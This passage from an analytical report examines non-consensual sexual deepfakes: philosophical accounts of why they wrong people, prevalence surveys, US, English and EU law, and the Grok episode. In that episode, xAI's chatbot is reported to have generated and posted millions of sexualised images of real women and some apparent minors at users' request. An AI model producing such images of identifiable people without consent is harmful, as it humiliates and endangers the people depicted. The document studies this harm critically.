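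Both cases show that "she will never know" is a poor defence, but they don't show that making the secret picture is wrong. The trespasser uses your bed and the rapist uses the victim's body, but the man with the image generator uses nothing of the woman's unless her likeness belongs to her in a comparable way. In general it doesn't, since anyone may show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph and ask for the same cut.

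Kirkpatrick tries to define a narrower right. In his view, each of us has an interest in being the only author of the actions people see us perform. A deepfake uses a person's face in a performance she never gave. He holds that this wrongs her whether or not anyone finds out, and that any later distress or damage to her career is a further wrong. A fantasy is different because it creates nothing outside the mind.

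This is the most direct answer to Öhman, but it relies heavily on the difference between a thought and a file. A sceptic might ask why the file's existence matters so much if the man could delete it a second later. Kirkpatrick admits that the argument may not persuade people who don't already think the secret picture is wrong, and describes the disagreement as a stalemate of intuitions.

A company rarely has to settle whether a perfectly secret picture would be harmless, because Öhman's two conditions hardly ever hold for a hosted generator. The company may keep a copy, and the user can download the picture and send it to anyone. The woman in the picture bears that risk without having agreed to it, which is a good reason to refuse either way. All 10 perpetrators in the study *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* had both made and shared pictures. That is weak evidence about makers in general, since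 someone who keeps a picture to himself is less likely to be found by researchers.

### Labels, drawings, look-alikes and the dead

The accounts disagree more about unusual cases than about a realistic nude of a colleague. Some of the answers below are the writers' own, and others are inferences from their arguments.

| Account | Is making it wrong if nobody shares it? | Does a label saying "fake" remove the wrong? | Does it cover drawings? | Chance look-alikes? | The dead? |
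|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öhman | Only as part of a wider practice | No | Only if drawing became a means of oppressing women | Unclear | Unclear |
| Citron | Perhaps, but exhibition is the main concern | No | Perhaps, if the person is recognisable | Unclear | Unclear |
| de Ruiter | Probably | It removes only the deception | No, only realistic images | Probably not | Yes, and relatives should decide |
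| Rini and Cohen | Yes, as domination | No, though it may protect memory | Perhaps, as domination | Perhaps, if she has to deny it | Mostly not |
| Story and Jenkins | Perhaps not | Not entirely | Yes, but they are less worrying | No, because tampering is intentional | It depends how long ago the person died |
| Benn | Yes | No | Yes, if made from a photograph | No | Unclear |
| Kirkpatrick | Yes | No | Not if drawn by hand | No | Yes, without permission |

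None of these writers gives a company much reason to accept a label as a substitute for consent. A label can stop viewers from believing the scene happened, but the woman may object to the picture for other reasons. Kirkpatrick compares the picture to a forged signature, which is still a forgery even if the bank spots it. Story and Jenkins think a vivid picture can affect how people see someone even after they know it is false.

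Drawings are a harder case. Kirkpatrick allows an artist to paint a celebrity or caricature a politician without permission, because the artist interprets the subject through his own skill. But a good artist can also draw a pencil nude of a colleague that everyone in the office recognises. If he passes it round, she will be humiliated even though he used no software. Kirkpatrick could condemn the humiliation, but his central argument doesn't apply to the drawing.

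The difference matters less for a generator, because software does the drawing whatever the style. Benn points out that an app can easily make a photograph look like a cartoon, and that this doesn't remove the need for consent. A company that refuses realistic nudes of real people therefore has good reason to refuse cartoon versions too, at least when the person remains recognisable. This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary political caricature, which is not sexual.

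A generator may also produce an imaginary woman who happens to look like a real one. Resemblance alone can't give the real woman a complaint, or almost every realistic face would need somebody's permission. Benn borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not depicted Churchill, because nothing connects the trail to him. For the same reason, a woman who makes pornography hasn't used her identical twin's image, though the twin may be embarrassed by it.

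The connection Benn has in mind usually comes from a photograph. It can exist even if nobody could recognise the person, as in a blurred picture or one taken from the neck down. If the connection never breaks, everyone whose photograph was in an image generator's training data might have a complaint about any pornography the generator makes. Benn leaves open where it breaks, but suggests that one pixel of someone's skin colour is probably too little to maintain it. A single photograph among billions in the training data seems closer to the pixel than to a face swap.

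If a user knows that a picture happens to resemble a real person and chooses it for that reason, the resemblance is no longer an accident. It is also not an accident if he describes a neighbour's appearance in the prompt without naming her.

Many people would object to a sexual picture of someone who died last month, even though the dead can't be embarrassed or have to issue denials. De Ruiter would leave the decision to the next of kin, who usually know best what the person wanted. The actor Robin Williams left instructions barring commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. But a relative's permission seems a weak basis for a sexual picture, because nobody else can give that permission on behalf of a living person.

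### What surveys and experiments have found

Public opinion can show whether philosophers' intuitions are widely shared, though it can't settle whether an act is wrong. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos made without consent. Participants considered the pornographic ones extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for making them.

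Participants thought the pornographic videos no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional. A label substantially reduced how wrong they thought other deepfakes were, such as one of somebody taking illegal drugs. This is consistent with people objecting to a drug video mainly because it is a lie and to a sexual one mainly for another reason. In a follow-up study, participants judged making and sharing a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a real intimate picture without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

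In a study published in 2024, the 315 Americans surveyed strongly opposed both making and sharing AI-generated intimate images of real people, but they opposed sharing more. Some were more tolerant of people who only looked for such images.

People's reactions also depend on who the victim is. Dolan (2022) reports a study in which participants perceived less harm when the victim was a man or a celebrity. The result for men fits Öhman's comparison of Lawrence with Bush, but the result for celebrities doesn't support it, since Lawrence is a celebrity. People may assume that such images come with fame, but that is a poor basis for a company's rule, because a famous actress has not agreed to sexual pictures by appearing in films.

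Estimates of how many people this happens to vary enormously. A survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, also published in 2024, found that 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% said they had made, shared or otherwise dealt in it. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, found far higher rates among 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, whom he surveyed in January 2025:

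| Experience with naked AI-generated images | Share of teenagers |
|---|---|
| Had created at least one with a nudification tool | 55.3% |
| Had received at least one | 54.4% |
| Someone had made one of them without consent | 36.3% |
| Someone had shared one of them without consent | 33.2% |

Many of the pictures teenagers made were of themselves, so the first figure doesn't measure abuse. The third figure would mean that more than a third of American teenagers had been victims, and there are reasons to doubt it. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form and the questions agreed to let their child take part. Those families may differ from the rest, even though the researcher used quotas to match the sample to the population. Of the 936 teenagers who began the survey, 264 were outside the age range, so the panel's records were not very reliable.

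Steel's figures also look high beside other research. A meta-analysis of ordinary sexting found that 14.8% of adolescents had created sexual images and 27.4% had received them. In Britain, a 2024 survey found that 14% of under-16s had come across a sexual AI image in the previous year. Nudification tools may have spread quickly since then, and Steel calls his figures a lower bound partly because teenagers may not know about every picture of themselves. Even so, 36% is probably too high for American teenagers as a whole, though a much smaller share would still be a great many children.

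According to the research review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, the wider uncertainty is partly due to studies often counting deepfakes together with real intimate pictures shared without consent. This makes it hard to get a separate figure for either.

In a survey reported by PsyPost, people who made intimate AI images of real people most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and people who shared the images most often called it fun or a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation. Current and former partners were the most common targets.

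In that survey, more of the people who had shared pictures had shared them of men (56%) than of women (41%). This is surprising because Benn cites a 2019 count in which 99% of pornographic deepfakes online used women's faces. The figures may differ because pictures that friends send each other as a joke needn't resemble what people post on pornography sites. If the survey is right, the practice is less one-sided than Öhman assumed, and an account based only on the oppression of women would leave out many victims.

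The harm can be severe. After a fabricated sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub circulated in 2018, strangers messaged her to ask what she charged for sex. She went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and later said that she had begun to censor herself. According to research that Steel summarises, other victims avoid social media and worry when they are in public about who has seen the pictures.

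These harms don't depend on viewers believing a picture is real. It is less clear whether they differ from the harms of sharing a genuine intimate picture. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) note in *There is nothing fake about the harm* that few researchers have examined the question.

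## The law on pictures of identifiable people

American law is strictest about fabricated sexual pictures when they show a real child. The government can generally punish someone for a picture of an imaginary child only if it is obscene, but a morphed image of a real child counts as child pornography even if it isn't obscene. Adults have less protection, especially if the picture isn't sexual.

### Morphed images of real children

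The federal definition of child pornography, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, includes any picture that someone has made or altered so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A person is an identifiable minor if they meet two conditions:

1. They were under 18 when someone made or altered the picture, or the maker used an image of them from before they turned 18.
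2. Others can recognise them as an actual person from their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark.

The first condition protects a 30-year-old woman if someone puts her old school photograph into a sexual scene. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is, so they can bring a case before anyone has traced the victim.

The picture doesn't have to pass for a photograph. A defendant also can't escape conviction by proving that nobody used an actual child to make it, although the PROTECT Act allows that defence for virtual CSAM. But the picture must show sexually explicit conduct, meaning sexual acts or a "lascivious" display of the genitals or pubic area, so a fabricated nude in an ordinary pose may not qualify.

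The Supreme Court did not rule on this provision in 2002, since it had not been challenged. But in a passage that the *Anderegg* opinion quotes, as reproduced by Law.co, the Court suggested that morphed images are closer to the films in *Ferber* than other virtual images are, because they involve the interests of real children. That comment did not resolve the issue, so lower courts have had to decide whether the First Amendment protects a picture that uses a child's face but records no abuse.

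One of the defendants was a lawyer, Dean Boland, who made morphed images to help people accused of child pornography offences. In 2004 he took stock photographs of two girls, aged five and six, and altered them to show the girls in sexual scenes. He showed the before-and-after versions in court to demonstrate that a viewer couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real child. The girls' parents sued him. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl, the statutory minimum, which requires no proof of actual loss.

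The judges compared the girls' injury to defamation. The comparison is imperfect because Boland had shown his audience that the pictures were fake. Their better argument was that he had created lasting sexual images of recognisable children. Boland replied that such an image harms a child only if she learns of it while still a minor and it distresses her. The judges answered that the same reasoning would excuse a collector who kept photographs of real abuse to himself.

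They also thought that morphed images have little value as expression. A film about teenage lovers may need young-looking actors, but it never needs a particular child's face. Boland could have made his point in court with pictures of adults. His good intentions didn't protect him, and good intentions wouldn't protect someone who made morphed images of children to test an image generator's safeguards.

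John Hotaling put the faces of six girls on adult bodies and argued that the pictures merely recorded his fantasies, a defence close to the pervert's dilemma. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit asked whether the pictures affected the interests of an actual minor. It decided that they did because the girls were recognisable, and said that the harm begins when someone creates the image. But Hotaling had also labelled many of the files with the girls' real first names and formatted them for a website, so the decision is weaker authority on someone who plainly meant to keep his pictures to himself.

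In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court explained that child pornography falls outside the First Amendment because producing it involves a crime, the abuse of a child. Putting a girl's face on an adult's body involves no such abuse, so the Eighth Circuit refused in *United States v. Anderson* (2014) to treat this kind of morphed image as automatically unprotected.

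Jeffrey Anderson, who had sent such an image to his eleven-year-old half-sister on Facebook, still lost his case. The judges found that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the girl and no less restrictive way to do it. The Supreme Court had struck down a ban on virtual CSAM in 2002 because the alleged harms depended on crimes that viewers might commit later, whereas the harm to Anderson's half-sister followed directly from the picture.

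The Fifth Circuit judges in *United States v. Mecham* (2020) disagreed with *Anderson*'s legal theory. Clifford Mecham had more than 30,000 files that used the faces of his four granddaughters, and said he had made them to get back at his family for cutting him off. The judges declined to read as much as *Anderson* had into one paragraph of a case about animal cruelty videos. They pointed out that if only records of sexual abuse lost First Amendment protection, the government might also be unable to punish a man who films his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera. They upheld Mecham's conviction but ordered a new sentence, because the trial judge had wrongly added a penalty for sadistic material.

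All four men lost, so the disagreement has made little practical difference. It could matter more to someone who keeps a morphed image at home. The *Mecham* judges left open whether such a person could rely on *Stanley*, and *Anderegg* may encourage defendants to try. Their case would be weaker than Anderegg's, because a real child has an interest in having the picture destroyed, as in *Osborne*.

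Jason (2025) argues in the *Alabama Law Review* that states may ban all pornographic material that uses an identifiable minor, even if the child never learns of it, because the material violates the child's dignity. State courts have reached different results under their own laws. New Hampshire's highest court ruled in 2008 that the state couldn't punish a man for possessing morphed images, since no child had taken part in a sexual performance. The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland (2025) read its state's law as covering morphed images of identifiable children under sixteen, but not pictures of imaginary children.

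### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Federal law has no equivalent ban on making a sexual picture of an adult. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) instead makes it a crime to publish one, and requires online platforms to remove intimate images when the person shown asks. To convict someone of publishing a fabricated picture of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

1. The picture displays the face, likeness or another distinguishing feature of an identifiable person.
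2. It is a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate picture, made or altered by technical means, that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic one.
3. The defendant knowingly published it through an online service.
4. The person shown did not consent to its publication.
5. The person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.
6. What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
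7. The defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

An intimate picture is essentially one that shows a sexual act, uncovered genitals or a woman's bare nipples. The Act therefore doesn't cover a fake picture of a colleague in swimwear or underwear, however realistic. The offence doesn't cover a cartoon of her naked, or making a fake nude and showing it to nobody. Congress didn't define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending a fake nude privately to one friend counts.

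Consent must be "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary", and given without force, fraud or coercion. Consent to making a picture does not include consent to publishing it, so a woman who lets her boyfriend generate a nude of her hasn't given him permission to post it.

The fifth element fits genuine pictures better than fabricated ones. In Kirkpatrick's example of the re-enacted pornographic scene, the defendant could argue that the actor had already exposed everything the copy shows. But the actor's complaint isn't about exposure, so the Act might not address what is wrong with the copy.

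The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors must prove an intention to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually, but they needn't prove harm. This offence can cover a fabricated nude that isn't explicit enough to be child pornography. The Act also punishes threats, but the maximum for threatening an adult with a fake is 18 months, compared with two years for a genuine picture. The reason for this difference is hard to see, since a fake can frighten its victim just as much.

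The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the picture and states in good faith that it was published without the person's consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. If someone reposts a cropped version, the victim may have to send another request.

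Removal requires much less than a conviction does. The victim doesn't have to show harm, and the relevant wording doesn't expressly require the picture to be realistic, so it may cover a recognisable drawing. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from liability, but one that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a penalty. The Act provides no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove doubtful pictures, including some that adult performers published willingly.

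The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. On the day the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make them. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose requests had produced no result within 48 hours.

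The FTC has also sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. In its template letter, the agency treats such a company as a "covered platform", a term that mainly describes services where users post their own material. This classification is easy to accept for a website that displays its users' pictures in a public gallery, but more doubtful for one that only returns each picture to the person who requested it. However, the definition also includes services that regularly make non-consensual intimate images available. The agency appears not to have sued any company under the removal duty by early December 2026.

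Federal authorities have closed some websites directly. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports a June operation. In October, the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced the seizure of two more, in an action against both CSAM and non-consensual intimate images.

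### Creation, realism and clothing in Europe

England and Wales punish people for making explicit deepfakes without consent as well as for sharing them. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share or threaten to share an intimate image, including a deepfake, without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence to intentionally create an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to request one. The sharing offence has been in force since January 2024 and the creation offence since February 2026.

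Prosecutors don't have to prove that the maker meant to share the picture or upset anyone. The maker is guilty if the person shown didn't consent and the maker didn't reasonably believe they had, though a reasonable excuse is a defence. The man in Öhman's example, who makes a video that nobody else can ever see, would be guilty under English law but not under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The English definition of an intimate picture is also broader, because it treats a person's genitals, buttocks or breasts as exposed even if underwear covers them. It doesn't mention swimwear, so a fabricated picture of a colleague in a bikini is a less certain case than one of her in underwear, although both may show the same amount of skin. The distinction makes some sense, because people wear swimwear at the beach and usually choose who sees them in underwear. It is less convincing when someone has digitally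 removed the rest of a woman's clothes.

The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains further offences and duties on companies that make or host these tools. According to Kingsley Napley, it will be an offence to take an intimate photograph without consent, or to copy one that the sender had made viewable only for a limited time. Courts can also order an offender to delete an image. The firm says the Act takes effect on 29 June 2026, but that can't be right for all of it, because the official text marks some sections as not yet in force.

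The European Union's minimum standard is narrower. Article 5 of Directive (EU) 2024/1385 requires member states to criminalise sharing a fabricated sexual picture with the public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It does not require them to criminalise making such a picture without sharing it. The fabricated picture must also make the person appear to engage in sexually explicit activities, whereas a genuine picture need only show intimate parts. On a literal reading, a fake nude of a woman standing in a room falls outside the minimum. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply, and they can pass stricter laws.

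In 2025, Denmark's government proposed an amendment to the Copyright Act that would let people object when someone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice, whether or not it is sexual. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. Of these measures, only the Danish amendment would clearly cover a picture of the colleague in swimwear. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026.

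| Law | Is making the picture enough? | Must it look real? | Underwear or swimwear | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on morphed images of minors | Yes | Not expressly | Only if the picture still counts as sexually explicit conduct | In force |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act offence | No | Yes | Neither | In force since May 2025 |
| England and Wales, sharing | No | Yes | Underwear, but swimwear is uncertain | In force since January 2024 |
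| England and Wales, creating (adults) | Yes | Yes | Underwear, but swimwear is uncertain | In force since February 2026 |
| EU directive, fabricated pictures | No | Probably | Only if the person appears to engage in sexual activity | National laws due by June 2027 |
| Danish proposal | No | Yes | Both | Proposed in 2025 |

The English creation offence lets police act before a picture spreads, and it gives the victim a remedy even if nobody can prove who shared the file. The drawback is that police may search someone's devices for a picture that has affected nobody. Ost raised much the same objection to punishing possession of fabricated pictures of children, but the creation offence involves a real person who can complain.

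### False pictures that aren't sexual

Most fabricated pictures of real people show nothing intimate, and the people in them usually have to rely on older parts of civil law, most obviously defamation. In America, the plaintiff in a defamation case generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact to someone else, that the statement damaged the plaintiff's reputation, and that the defendant was at fault.

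A picture can convey a statement of fact. A realistic photograph of a teacher in handcuffs implies that the police arrested him. If that is false and he sues for defamation, he usually has to prove only that the defendant was careless, because he is a private person. The Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) requires a public official to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

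This test protects journalists who make honest mistakes, but it offers less help to someone who fabricates a picture, since he knows the event never happened. His better defence is that nobody would take the picture as a factual claim, so a clear label may defeat a defamation suit. This is consistent with Kugler and Pace's findings about labels on nonsexual fakes.

Many American states also recognise a claim called false light, for publicity that gives a false impression of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The impression needn't damage the person's reputation. A fabricated picture of a pacifist firing a rifle at a range might qualify, even if most viewers would admire her more after seeing it. But the claim requires wide publicity, so it doesn't cover a picture sent to a few friends. Some states, including New York, don't recognise the claim.

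Rights of publicity protect people against the commercial use of their name or likeness. They are most valuable to celebrities, though in many US states anyone can claim them. They can continue after death, for 70 years in California and 40 in New York. Tennessee updated its law in 2024 to cover imitations of a person's voice. England has no general right of this kind, though a celebrity can sue if an advertisement falsely suggests an endorsement.

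Courts have to protect some art that depicts real people. In 2001 the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, an American comedy act, because he had added little beyond a skilful likeness. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that depicted the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter as half-worm villains. Kirkpatrick would probably excuse both artists because they drew by hand, but California's test is how far the artist has transformed the likeness. A plain AI-generated portrait of a singer on a T-shirt would probably fail that test, while a grotesque caricature might pass.

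### Politicians, parody and elections

The leading American case on parody began in 1983, when *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock advertisement in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother. Small print at the bottom labelled it a parody. A jury decided that it wasn't libel, because nobody could reasonably take it as fact, but awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress.

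The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure can't recover damages for the distress caused by a publication like this without showing that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The Court reasoned that political cartoonists often try to hurt their subjects, and that a jury allowed to punish "outrageous" jokes might punish the ones it disliked.

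Unlike Falwell's parody, a realistic fake can deceive people. Several states have tried to ban deceptive pictures and videos of candidates around elections, but the First Amendment protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that falsity alone removes protection.

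California's attempt to restrict deceptive election content failed in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In 2024, Christopher Kohls made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal and later signed two laws on the subject. One restricted materially deceptive election content, generally in the 120 days before a vote, and let anyone who received such content sue. Parodies needed a label at least as large as any other text on the screen, and Kohls complained that this would leave little room for his video.

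Judge John Mendez blocked most of this law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes could threaten elections, but thought the state had restricted far more speech than necessary, because opponents could answer a false video and existing law already covered defamation. He also struck down the second law, which required large platforms to remove such content. He based that ruling on a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

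Kohls had less success in Minnesota, where a federal judge refused in January 2025 to block a similar law. She found that the law probably didn't cover his labelled parodies, because it applied only to fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. A narrow ban on deceptive fakes might therefore survive, but the judge didn't decide whether the law was constitutional.

American courts are more permissive toward fabricated political pictures than fabricated intimate ones, partly because a correction can undo more of the damage from a political picture. If a fabricated photograph shows a senator taking a bribe, the senator can deny it, reporters can investigate, and voters who believe the denial have no further reason to think worse of her. A correction helps her less if the picture shows her naked, because she still has to face people who have seen it, even if everyone knows it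 is fake.

A ban on deceptive political pictures also gives officials much more opportunity to suppress criticism of the government than a ban on intimate images does, because it requires them to decide what is true about the people who appoint them or compete with them for power. Enforcing a ban on intimate images mostly requires them to decide what the picture shows and whether the person agreed, though prosecutors could still apply the ban selectively.

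The argument that false pictures can be corrected is weakest just before an election, when a fake can reach voters before the denial does. A fabricated picture of a candidate collapsing, published on the last evening of a campaign, might change votes that can't be recast. That is a good reason for a narrow law about fakes that people would believe, but not for requiring a label that makes a joke unwatchable.

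Some pictures are both intimate and political. In July 2025 the animated comedy *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic fabricated sequence of President Trump walking naked through a desert. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, its makers could argue that a reasonable viewer wouldn't mistake it for real footage and that satire of a president is a matter of public concern. Those arguments seem strong for *South Park* but would be much weaker for someone who made a convincing sex video of a local councillor and called it satire.

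## The Grok case and the new duties on makers of image generators

Most laws on fabricated intimate pictures target the individuals who make or share them. These laws fit awkwardly with what happened on the social network X at the end of 2025, when a company's chatbot made and posted the pictures at users' request. Britain and the European Union have since passed laws aimed at the makers of such tools.

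### What users asked Grok to do

Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes Grok, a chatbot with an account there. Users could ask that account to alter a photograph, and Grok posted the result publicly. X added a picture-editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

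Requests surged after Musk's post. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before it and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Many users asked Grok to undress real women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture of herself.

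Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Comparing the Grok case with the forum gives some idea of the scale, but a video of a sexual act is usually worse than a still picture of someone in a bikini.

### Where the three million comes from

The most quoted figure is that Grok made three million sexualised images in eleven days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The CCDH classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample,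 which scales up to about 23,000.

If the sample was random, chance has little effect on the larger estimate, perhaps 30,000 either way. The estimate for children depends on only 101 pictures, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition matters more than the sampling. The CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Pictures of Musk in a bikini or an invented woman in swimwear on a beach would both count. The three million therefore covers more than pictures that undressed a real person without consent, though it surely includes a great many of them.

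The New York Times produced a lower estimate of 1.8 million, but it counted only sexualised images of women. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images showed women in a sexualised way. The CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, as The Independent reports, so the two estimates roughly agree despite their different methods.

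*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined another 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone whom an AI model judged to look 18 or younger, so some of these people may have been 18-year-old adults.

### What X changed

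On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, but paying for a subscription doesn't give someone the right to undress a colleague in a picture. About a week later, X said it would stop everyone from using the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis."

The restrictions on X had a large effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Charging for the feature would mainly reduce the number of pictures, so the fall in the share suggests that X also changed what Grok would draw.

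Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Any rule that lists garments has this weakness, because a woman whose clothes someone has digitally removed has much the same complaint whichever swimsuit replaces them.

X's restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics found that these could produce pictures of full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than those on X. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok-generated pictures of people who appeared to be minors, and it reported the pictures to French regulators.

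Removing existing pictures was a separate problem. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

### The investigations

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened one on 26 January, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, followed on 3 February. Authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States also began investigations in January. Private plaintiffs have also sued, including in *Doe v. X Corp*.

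An update from Ofcom (2026) on 3 February shows that existing British law covered only part of the case. The Online Safety Act applies to services on which users share material with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. It covers X because Grok posted its pictures where other users could see them. A picture that the Grok app makes for one person is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and then the company's duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom therefore said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which made the most explicit pictures.

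The ICO's investigation is broader in this respect and covers both X and xAI. The ICO is examining whether they used people's personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they had proper safeguards against harmful pictures of real people.

On 3 February Ofcom was still gathering evidence through legally binding requests for information. Before it could make a final decision against X, it would have to publish a provisional one and consider the company's reply. It said such investigations typically take months.

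Criminal law was also a poor fit. The English offence of creating or requesting an intimate deepfake took effect only on 6 February, about a month after the surge. A user accused of the older sharing offence could argue that he had shared nothing, because Grok's account had posted the picture. In America, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offence doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini.

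### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that the EU prohibits. They have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns intimate pictures of real people. It covers an AI system that generates or manipulates images, videos, audio or similar material if the result meets three conditions:

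1. It is "realistic".
2. It shows the intimate parts of an "identifiable natural person", or shows that person engaged in sexually explicit activities.
3. The person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to it.

The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it, define "realistic" by whether the person's face, voice or body is credible. The setting needn't be credible, so a convincing nude of a colleague on the moon would count. The body needn't match the colleague's real one either, so it is no defence that a fabricated nude reveals nothing true about her. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

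"Intimate parts" include the genitals, the pubic area, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The recitals expressly exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. So the ban doesn't cover a fake picture of a colleague in ordinary swimwear. It would have covered the nude pictures of identifiable people that Grok's app and website could produce, but not much of what Grok posted on X in January.

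The word "identifiable" excludes sexual pictures of imaginary adults. The regulation doesn't say who must be able to identify the person. Most viewers wouldn't recognize a private individual, but her family would, and a test that didn't count their recognition would protect only celebrities.

The person shown must consent to the particular generation or manipulation. A woman who once posed for an erotic photographer has therefore not agreed to a new picture. A company that sells a tool meant for intimate pictures must have a reliable way to obtain and prove this consent. An "I have permission" checkbox seems unlikely to be enough, because it records only what the user claims.

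Changes such as a new background or better contrast are exempt if they neither expose more of the body nor alter the sexual activity. This lets ordinary photo editors work on pictures that already show nudity. It also means the ban doesn't cover someone who brightens a stolen nude photograph, although sharing the photograph may still be a crime. Doctors may use AI to produce images of a patient's body without consent if the patient can't give it, for instance in an emergency.

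Article 5(1)(bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. It uses the definition in Directive 2011/93/EU, so it covers virtual CSAM but generally not ordinary cartoons. The ban applies regardless of consent and even if the child isn't identifiable. An imaginary adult needs no protection from a picture, but the EU objects to virtual CSAM even without a particular victim because, according to the regulation, such systems may normalise and perpetuate sexual violence against children.

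### When a general-purpose generator breaks the ban

A nudification app clearly breaks the ban on intimate pictures, because making them without consent is what it is for. A general-purpose generator is harder, since almost any capable one could produce a forbidden picture if it had no safeguards. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, breaks either ban only if all of these are true:

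1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make forbidden pictures "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get them without "significant technical modification".
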